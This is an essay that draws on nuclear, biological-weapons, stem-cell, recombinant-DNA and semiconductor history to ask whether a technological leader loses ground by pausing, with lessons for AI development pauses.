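President Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the United States in building an atomic bomb, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. William Burr (2009) of the National Security Archive found that on September 20, 1949, CIA analysts were still estimating that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier, and Truman announced the test three days after the CIA's estimate.

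Those who knew the most secrets tended to make the worst guesses about when the Soviets would get the bomb. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought Soviet industry too backward for such a project. Gordin says these obstacles slowed the Soviets more than the physics did. But uranium turned out to be fairly common, and Stalin could direct the whole economy toward the bomb regardless of what civilians went without. Burr says spying also saved the Soviets a year or two. Groves knew more about the spying than any other forecaster but seems to have left it out of his estimates.

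Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had a better estimate than Groves. They wrote in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that secrecy rules kept such people from challenging Groves, whose view became the government's.

American estimates of China's position in AI also assume that advanced chips are a bottleneck and that Chinese industry will take years to get around it. That may be right. But Gordin points out that the forecasters of the 1940s had an easier job than AGI forecasters, because they were watching a single rival and already knew exactly how the technology worked.

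### What the monopoly was good for

For four years, only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it didn't use them to dominate the Soviet Union or stop it from catching up. One reason is that it had very few. In January 1946, military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, counting reserves. The United States had about seven at the end of that year, 13 a year later and 50 by 1948. Secrecy hid these figures even from the planners, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how small the stockpile was.

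Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would strengthen his position with Moscow, but by late 1945 he realised it wasn't helping. Several generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was close to being a pacifist, also wanted this for a time, and saw a threat of war as part of a plan for world peace.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why no such attack took place. The public was tired of war, most of the army had gone home, and the United States didn't know where the Soviet atomic plants were. A strike would probably also have started a general war in which the Soviets overran Europe. Officials felt no urgency because they expected the monopoly to last. If they had accurately predicted how soon it would end, they would have been more alarmed, and Truman might have seen less time for diplomacy and more reason for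 war.

This is limited evidence against the assumption that a leader will turn a technological lead into domination, because the United States, with seven bombs and no target list, was far from having a decisive strategic advantage. The monopoly may still have protected Western Europe, where American forces were too small to stop a Soviet invasion, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have invaded.

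### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Countries would keep reactors for power and research, and the United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal, and Baruch made it harsher. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities. If the talks then broke down, the United States would know where to find the Soviet program and would still have its bombs. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that Washington was asking Moscow to show its only two cards, its resources and its progress, and would decide only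 afterward whether to go on with the game.

The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order and put disarmament first. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months, and domestic law would punish anyone who cheated. Only the United States had any bombs at the time. In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept working on bombs throughout the talks, so the United States lost none of its lead by negotiating.

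Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb, and Andrei Gromyko, who delivered the Soviet reply, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Stalin also feared foreign inspectors as much as the Americans feared a secret Soviet project. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet sites to attack. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades.

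Other researchers put more weight on the plan's terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study concluding that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Both explanations can be true, since Stalin probably wouldn't have accepted even a fair offer, and a plan that left him in second place until its last stage gave him an easy reason to refuse. Salib and Goldstein expect China to object to a freeze for the same reason.

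### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended the US nuclear monopoly and set off a secret debate in Washington. Some physicists, led by Edward Teller, wanted a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, or "superbomb". It would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms and would be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

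The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and they met on October 29 and 30, 1949. In their report, quoted in York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, they estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present advised against it. They wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" because its power had no upper limit. Six wanted an unconditional promise never to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge.

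The advisers knew that the Soviets might build a superbomb even if the United States didn't. They argued that an American program wouldn't deter the Soviets, and that if Moscow ever used a superbomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its many atomic bombs. They also recommended building more and better atomic bombs, including small ones for the battlefield.

Teller had long thought restraint futile. In a 1945 letter to Fermi, printed in Galison and Bernstein's *In any light*, he wrote that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States didn't, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it.

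Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. By Bundy's account, he asked whether the Russians could build one, and when everyone nodded, he said there was no choice. He was right about the Russians, who had started their own program by 1949 at the latest.

| First test of | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 |
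| A device with some fusion | Spring 1951 | August 1953 |
| A superbomb | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| A superbomb suitable for aircraft | March 1954 | November 1955 |

### Would waiting have cost anything?

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later worked out what might have happened if Truman had taken the advice. He assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have continued its other nuclear work, including the 500-kiloton atomic bomb it tested in November 1952.

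The Soviets would still have tested their first device with some fusion in August 1953, as they did. It was probably a little weaker than the big American atomic bomb, so it wouldn't have put them ahead. But American aircraft would have detected the debris, and the United States would have begun a crash program at once. The real program took 33 months from Truman's decision to the first superbomb. York expects that a later one would have been as fast or faster, because by 1953 scientists had better computers and more experience with fusion. The United States would then have had a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

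| Scenario | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | Three years ahead |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | Nine months to three years ahead |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | From two months ahead to five months behind |

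York argues that even in the worst case, a few months wouldn't have mattered. Getting from a first test to a useful number of weapons takes years, and the United States could produce them faster than the Soviet Union. Its atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. This makes the loss from a change of leader in the break-even condition close to zero. The possible gain was that the superbomb might have come late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree on limits. York thinks the chance of that was well below even but worth a small risk.

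York's most probable scenario assumes that the Soviets would have been slower without an American example. After the American test of November 1952, they knew that a much better design existed. A 2025 article on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists website argues that fallout from the test may also have revealed the secret, which was to compress the fusion fuel strongly. The British learned it from Soviet fallout in 1955. Soviet weapon designers later denied learning anything useful from the American debris. If they were telling the truth, York's worst case becomes more likely, though knowing that the design could work must have helped them.

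York also assumes the Americans would have had the right idea in time. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, Bethe (1982) explains that the design Teller was promoting in 1949 rested on faulty calculations, as the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam discovered in 1950. By January 1951, Teller did not know how to save the program. The solution came that spring, partly from Ulam's work on ordinary atomic bombs.

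That supports York's argument in one way, because the advisers wanted more of that work. But no one could predict when the insight would come. If it had taken a year longer than in York's slowest case, the United States would have been 17 months behind in the worst scenario, instead of five. Its atomic bombs would still have deterred an attack, but the longer delay is harder to dismiss.

Lewis Strauss, the commissioner who had pushed hardest for the superbomb, believed that waiting would have left the United States at Moscow's mercy. Bundy calls this "almost surely nonsense" and accepts York's technical case, but he argues that a president who chose to stay out of the race and then saw the Soviets apparently break through could not have escaped terrible political damage at home.

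The loss of the American atomic monopoly supports Bundy's view. The military balance changed slowly, since the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951. Yet Burr writes that the 1949 test helped cause a huge American military build-up and emboldened Stalin to back North Korea's invasion of the South. This suggests that a government can be harmed by losing a lead well before its rival has a usable weapon.

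York also knew the Soviet test dates when he made his case. Truman's intelligence service had just been wrong by almost four years, and he had good reason to fear that it was wrong again. York's case therefore shows that waiting would probably have been safe, but not that Truman could have known it. The advisers' argument about retaliation was better in this respect because it didn't depend on when the Soviets would succeed.

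### The offer nobody made

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between his two options but should have had a third, which was to propose that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union test a superbomb. Neither country could be sure its weapon worked without a test. Fermi and Rabi had pointed out that other countries could probably detect a test from far away, and American aircraft had just shown they could, so the ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Theoretical work could have continued, which would have limited the loss if the Soviets cheated.

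This resembles Irving's conditional pause, with a clear sign of when to resume. Nobody studied the idea. Secrecy kept the advisers from campaigning, and Oppenheimer told a friend that any plan looser than the official one would cause too much dissent to get through the government in time. In 1952, Vannevar Bush privately urged Secretary of State Acheson to seek a ban before the first superbomb test, but the program already had too much support to stop.

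Bundy admits that Stalin might well have refused, and says only that neither government ever asked the other. York went further in the preface to his book on the decision, writing that American policy had made the arms race move substantially faster than the country's own security required (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors*, 2011).

### A ban without inspectors

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon unilaterally gave up a whole class of weapons. He renounced biological weapons and ordered the US stockpile destroyed, keeping only defensive research. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Poorer countries could also make germ weapons cheaply, so a powerful country had little interest in showing how well they worked.

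The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its program. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug industry. Biopreparat and the military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make germs that resisted treatment. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's claim to have ended the American program and assumed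 that the Americans had hidden it better.

In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but didn't grasp the scale of the weapons program until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. The Soviet Union had violated the treaty for nearly all the years it had been in force.

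American restraint, even with a treaty, didn't restrain the Soviets, and it may have tempted them by letting them get ahead unopposed. Anyone who expects a rival to follow a good example on AI has to explain why that would work better than it did with the Soviets.

The Soviet lead in biological weapons does not seem to have given the country any usable advantage, however. A secret weapon can't deter or threaten anyone, and using it would have risked nuclear retaliation. Contagious diseases might also have spread back to Soviet cities. The only people the program is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. It could have killed a great many others in a war, but an American program wouldn't have prevented that, and would have led to more accidents and taught more people how to make such weapons.

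Both Nixon and Oppenheimer's committee relied on an existing arsenal strong enough to make the rival's new weapon nearly useless. A country with such an arsenal can risk unilateral restraint even if it can't check what the other side is doing.

### Where AI is different

An AI developer that stops may have no such arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious limit. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces, being five months behind, York's worst case, might be a disaster. If it couldn't, AI would be more like the superbomb, and second place would be uncomfortable but bearable.

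AI is also easier to copy than the bomb was. The bomb's basic physics was public, and the US government published a report on the project, which the Soviets translated and printed in 30,000 copies. The Soviets also had excellent spies. They still needed four years after Hiroshima, because they couldn't use a stolen design without uranium, reactors and factories. Gordin adds that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. A stolen AI model can run within days on chips the thief already has, so AI leads are easier to lose. But a leader that stops also gives its rivals less to copy. York thought American restraint on the superbomb would have had this effect.

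AI is easier to monitor than nuclear weapons in some ways and harder in others. Companies sell their models, so rivals can test them, whereas Americans in 1948 could not inspect the Soviet bomb project. But a hydrogen bomb test could be detected from thousands of kilometres away, while a developer can train and use a dangerous model in an ordinary data centre. That is closer to the problem posed by Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that hid biological weapons work in drug factories. With no explosion to detect, proposals for verified AI agreements have to rely on counting chips.

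Finally, AI is a commercial product, unlike hydrogen bombs and anthrax. Truman could have declined to build the hydrogen bomb without any company losing customers, and Nixon gave up weapons that his own armed forces barely wanted. During a pause, AI companies would lose revenue and their customers would lose useful products. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect private companies to keep pushing AI forward whatever governments do, whereas governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its early decades.

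## What happened when a leader in a civilian technology slowed down?

Civilian technologies are a closer match for AI than weapons are, since they also attract private money. American biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, and the US government limited its funding of stem-cell research in 2001. American chipmakers lost their lead twice, in the 1980s and in the late 2010s, without anyone trying to slow down.

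### The limits on stem-cell funding

In 1998, James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Isolating them destroyed embryos, so the work was controversial from the start. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on existing colonies of these cells, known as lines, but not the creation or study of new ones. States, companies and private donors could still fund work on new lines. The limits lasted until March 2009.

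The rules were awkward to work under. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the older stem cell lines, so those lines were of little use for treating patients. A scientist with private money for new lines and federal money for old ones had to run two physically separate laboratories.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They took 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list the National Institutes of Health drew up in June 2001, and counted how many later papers from the United States and from other countries cited them each year. American science was losing ground in many fields at the time, so a falling American share wouldn't prove that the limits were to blame. They therefore made the same count for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Americans had also pioneered this field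 in 1998, but the limits didn't apply to it.

Their estimate is roughly the change in American citations relative to foreign ones in stem-cell research, divided by the same change in RNA interference. A result of 1 would mean the limits had no effect. For 2002 and 2003 the result was about 0.41, so American follow-up research was 59% lower than expected.

| Period | American follow-up research compared with the expected level |
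|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically significant difference |

Elite universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it from donors by 2006, twice what the federal government spent on the whole field in 2005. Some researchers teamed up with foreign scientists instead, and the number of these joint papers fell below the expected level only in 2001. State governments helped later, awarding their first research grants in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

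The fall in 2001 came too early for Bush's announcement to explain much of it. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so scientists must have started most of that year's papers before August. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged scientists, though some of the papers must have been under way before the election too. If they are right, uncertainty about the rules did about as much damage as the rules did.

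### Did other countries move ahead?

No country overtook the United States in human embryonic stem cell research as a whole. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,847 papers from 1999 to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of them, and Britain came second with 8%. The American share was the same in RNA interference. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) also found that the American contribution had stayed high.

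These findings conflict less with the earlier estimate than they seem to. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years, so a total for the whole period barely reflects the years in which Furman and colleagues found the biggest loss.

Other countries did move ahead in the work that the limits targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy*, found that the American share of papers on creating new lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005. Israel's share in the second period was 19%, and China and Britain had each gained almost 17 percentage points. Only 94 of the study's papers were about creating lines, so a few papers could change these shares a lot. The American share for the whole of 1998–2008 was 24%, so it must have recovered after 2005.

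Countries with permissive rules gained the most overall, producing 54% of stem-cell papers but only 37% of those on RNA interference. They gained share mainly from countries such as Germany and Japan, which restricted the research itself and not just the funding. The restrictive countries produced 11% of stem-cell papers and 25% of those on RNA interference. The United States lost little in the end from a limit that scientists could get around with private money, while other countries seem to have lost a good deal more from stricter limits.

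American restraint also encouraged some rivals. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working on regenerative medicine said that American reluctance had given them a real chance in the field. This differs from some of the race models, in which a leader that commits to going slowly gives its rivals less reason to hurry. The most alarming news from abroad came from the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk, who announced that he had created stem-cell lines matched to individual patients. His announcement set off a debate about whether American policy was too strict, but his results turned out to be fraudulent.

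No new leader emerged whose behaviour could be compared with America's, but some of the work moved to places that allowed what Bush had refused to fund. For someone who objected to destroying embryos, this was a poor result, because the location of the embryos made no moral difference. An AI pause could have the same problem if researchers moved to a country that let them continue. But simply withdrawing federal money would hardly slow AI, because private investors already pay for most of it.

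### A pause of seven months

In 1973, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, feared it might produce dangerous microbes. In a letter published in *Science* on July 26, 1974, and also in *Nature*, they asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

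Many scientists protested the pause in recombinant DNA research, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met for four days at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. A majority decided that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. A committee at the National Institutes of Health then worked out the details.

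The field was so small that two journals could reach nearly everyone able to do the experiments, and one conference centre could hold most of the leading researchers. The pause covered only the experiments that looked most dangerous, so scientists could continue most of their other work. It had a clear purpose, which was to give them time to agree on safety rules. Some entrepreneurs were already interested in the technique, but no product on the market depended on it.

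Foreign laboratories stopped too, so the pause gave no country a chance to overtake the United States. American researchers were still at the forefront in 1978, when Genentech, a California company, and its academic partners made human insulin in bacteria. Because the slowdown was coordinated, we can learn little from it about what would have happened if the Americans had stopped alone.

Berg and his colleagues did face public controversy as a result. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes the threats of regulation and political grandstanding that followed, and reports that Berg didn't want to say whether he regretted speaking out. But the scientists largely kept control of the rules. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the meeting contentious and gruelling, and says its organisers hoped that guidelines would let the science proceed without undue risk.

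Far fewer people lead today's frontier AI companies than attended Asilomar, so the number of people who have to agree is not the main obstacle to an AI pause. The larger obstacles are that the companies have far more money at stake than the biologists did, and that their governments see one another as rivals.

### How Japan took over memory chips

American engineers invented the transistor, and American companies dominated the chip industry for its first three decades. Then Japanese companies took over the market for DRAM, the memory computers use while running. *Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) gives each country's highest market share in each DRAM generation. The launch dates are from *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996).

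| Generation | Launched | American companies | Japanese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1970 | 95% | 5% |
| 4K | 1973 | 83% | 17% |
| 16K | 1976 | 59% | 41% |
| 64K | 1979 | 29% | 71% |
| 256K | 1982 | 8% | 92% |
| 1M | 1985 | 4% | 96% |
| 4M | 1989 | 2% | 98% |

The figures leave out the many chips that IBM and AT&T made for their own use. But among companies that sold memory to others, the Americans started with nearly the whole market and had almost disappeared from it two decades later.

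One reason was that American chipmakers were mostly specialised firms with little spare cash, so they cut investment in recessions and ran short of factories when demand returned. Japanese chipmakers belonged to large electronics companies that could keep paying for new factories.

The Americans also made a technical mistake. For the 64K generation, they tried new designs and new production methods at the same time and ran into trouble, while the Japanese enlarged a design they already knew how to make. The Japanese were lucky, too, that CMOS, a low-power type of chip they had learned to make for pocket calculators, later turned out to be the best choice for almost everything.

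During the 1985 recession, all but two of the American companies that sold DRAM stopped making it. By the late 1980s, Japan had 52% of the world market for all kinds of chips, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

Washington responded with a trade agreement in 1986, in which Japan promised to stop selling chips at unfairly low prices and to help foreign companies win 20% of its chip market within five years. In 1987, President Reagan decided that Japan had broken the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports. Foreign companies passed the 20% mark at the end of 1992. The rules against low prices were meant to help American chipmakers, who had lost their lead, but they burdened the more successful American computer industry, which needed cheap memory. Computer makers fought the rules and got them removed in 1991.

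The United States never regained its lead in memory chips, and by the mid-1990s Samsung of South Korea had overtaken the Japanese. American companies recovered through microprocessors and related chips. In 1996, they made 72% of the world's supply of these, while Japanese companies made 21%. Langlois and Steinmueller think luck mattered at least as much as strategy, because the personal computer created huge demand for the kind of chip Americans were already good at designing.

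For a few years, Japan's new lead in chips pushed American companies to improve. Japanese chips had between a tenth and half as many defects, so American companies copied Japanese quality control and had probably caught up by the early 1990s. This race to the top worked because customers could easily tell which chips failed and buy from someone else, but they can't easily tell which AI developer is more likely to lose control of a future model.

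### How Intel fell behind

Intel led the American recovery and then lost its lead in making the most advanced chips. It tried to shrink its circuits drastically while introducing several new techniques in the generation it called 10-nanometre. Too many of the chips were faulty, and fixing the process took three years, according to SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death*. By the time Intel was shipping large numbers, the Taiwanese company TSMC had sold more than half a million wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) of its rival 7-nanometre generation and was already sending out samples of the next one.

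Stratechery's 2018 article *Intel and the Danger of Integration* quotes a forecast that AMD, a competitor that used TSMC's factories, would be at least 18 months ahead of Intel. In 2020, Intel announced another six-month delay, this time to its 7-nanometre process. South China Morning Post's *How a decision 15 years ago contributed to Intel’s fall from grace* reports that Intel's market value then fell by about $50 billion.

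Intel is still trying to catch up. In July, it said it would start mass production with a process called 14A in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). It expects 14A to perform within 5% of TSMC's competing process (Shilov, 2026, *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*). Even if that forecast is right, Intel will have lost its lead for at least a decade because of a three-year technical problem.

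Intel had used its best factories mainly for its own chips, while TSMC makes chips that other companies design. When TSMC took the lead, Intel's competitors could use the best manufacturing process in the world. The change also concentrated the most advanced factories in Taiwan, which China claims.

In both the 1980s and the 2010s, the leader tried to change too much at once, and a rival with a more modest design overtook it. This somewhat supports Parrack's suggestion that steadier work might save AI companies from failed training runs. But the Japanese companies and TSMC weren't slow. They chose designs they could deliver on time and invested heavily in manufacturing them.

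### Does being first decide national power?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments pay too much attention to being first. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country's power depends more on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, than on whether it dominates a few important new industries (Wellisz, 2024, *Tomorrow’s Electricity*).

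Japan's experience with memory chips fits this argument. Japanese companies made nearly all the newest memory chips in 1990, but the United States bought computers on a huge scale. Between 1989 and 1994, chips for computers in North America grew from 15% to 24% of world chip sales, while chips for consumer goods in Japan fell from 13% to 10%. That demand helped American designers more than its lead in memory chips helped Japan.

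If Ding is right about AI too, a country could delay its next frontier models without losing much economic power, as long as its companies kept finding uses for the models they already had. Limits on using AI would do more economic damage than limits on training it. This supports Parrack's plan to cap research while leaving deployment alone. Ding also told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. Scott Alexander, by contrast, thinks China's best chance is in applications.

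Technologies spread slowly in the past partly because firms had to train workers and reorganise. AGI might do much of that work itself, so the country that had it first could also be the first to spread it. A developer could also use superintelligence to design weapons or build an even better AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Ding's argument therefore addresses worries about the economy, but not the concern that a short lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage. It also has little bearing on loss of control, because a careless developer could cause a disaster before its technology had spread.

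### How the choice of cases shapes the lesson

The lesson of a case can reverse depending on when we assess it. American stem cell research was 60% below its expected level in 2003, but by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. The American chip industry looked doomed in 1990, but by 1999 Langlois and Steinmueller could describe its comeback, led by Intel. They also note that policy writers who had warned loudly about the decline hardly mentioned the recovery. Intel has since fallen behind again.

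The choice of what to measure matters as much. The United States lost the memory-chip market but won the microprocessor market, and it fell behind in creating stem-cell lines but led in the rest of stem-cell research. Someone can therefore argue either that slowing down is dangerous or that it is safe by choosing which of these results to cite.

Leaders also tend to slow down when they have little to lose by it. The biologists gave up a few kinds of experiment for seven months, and Bush did not restrict private funding. An AI company that stopped training frontier models for a year would give up far more, so these two cases probably make restraint look safer than it would be for AI. The record also leaves out pauses that nobody tried because they would have had to give up too much.

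The chip cases may mislead in the opposite direction. Intel couldn't end its delay when it wanted to because its engineers didn't yet know how to make the process work, whereas an AI company that pauses on purpose keeps its staff and computers and can restart the next day. But Intel's rivals needed years to build each new generation of factories, and their chips didn't design the next generation by themselves. If AI speeds up AI research, a company that stops for a year may find the new leader pulling further away each month.
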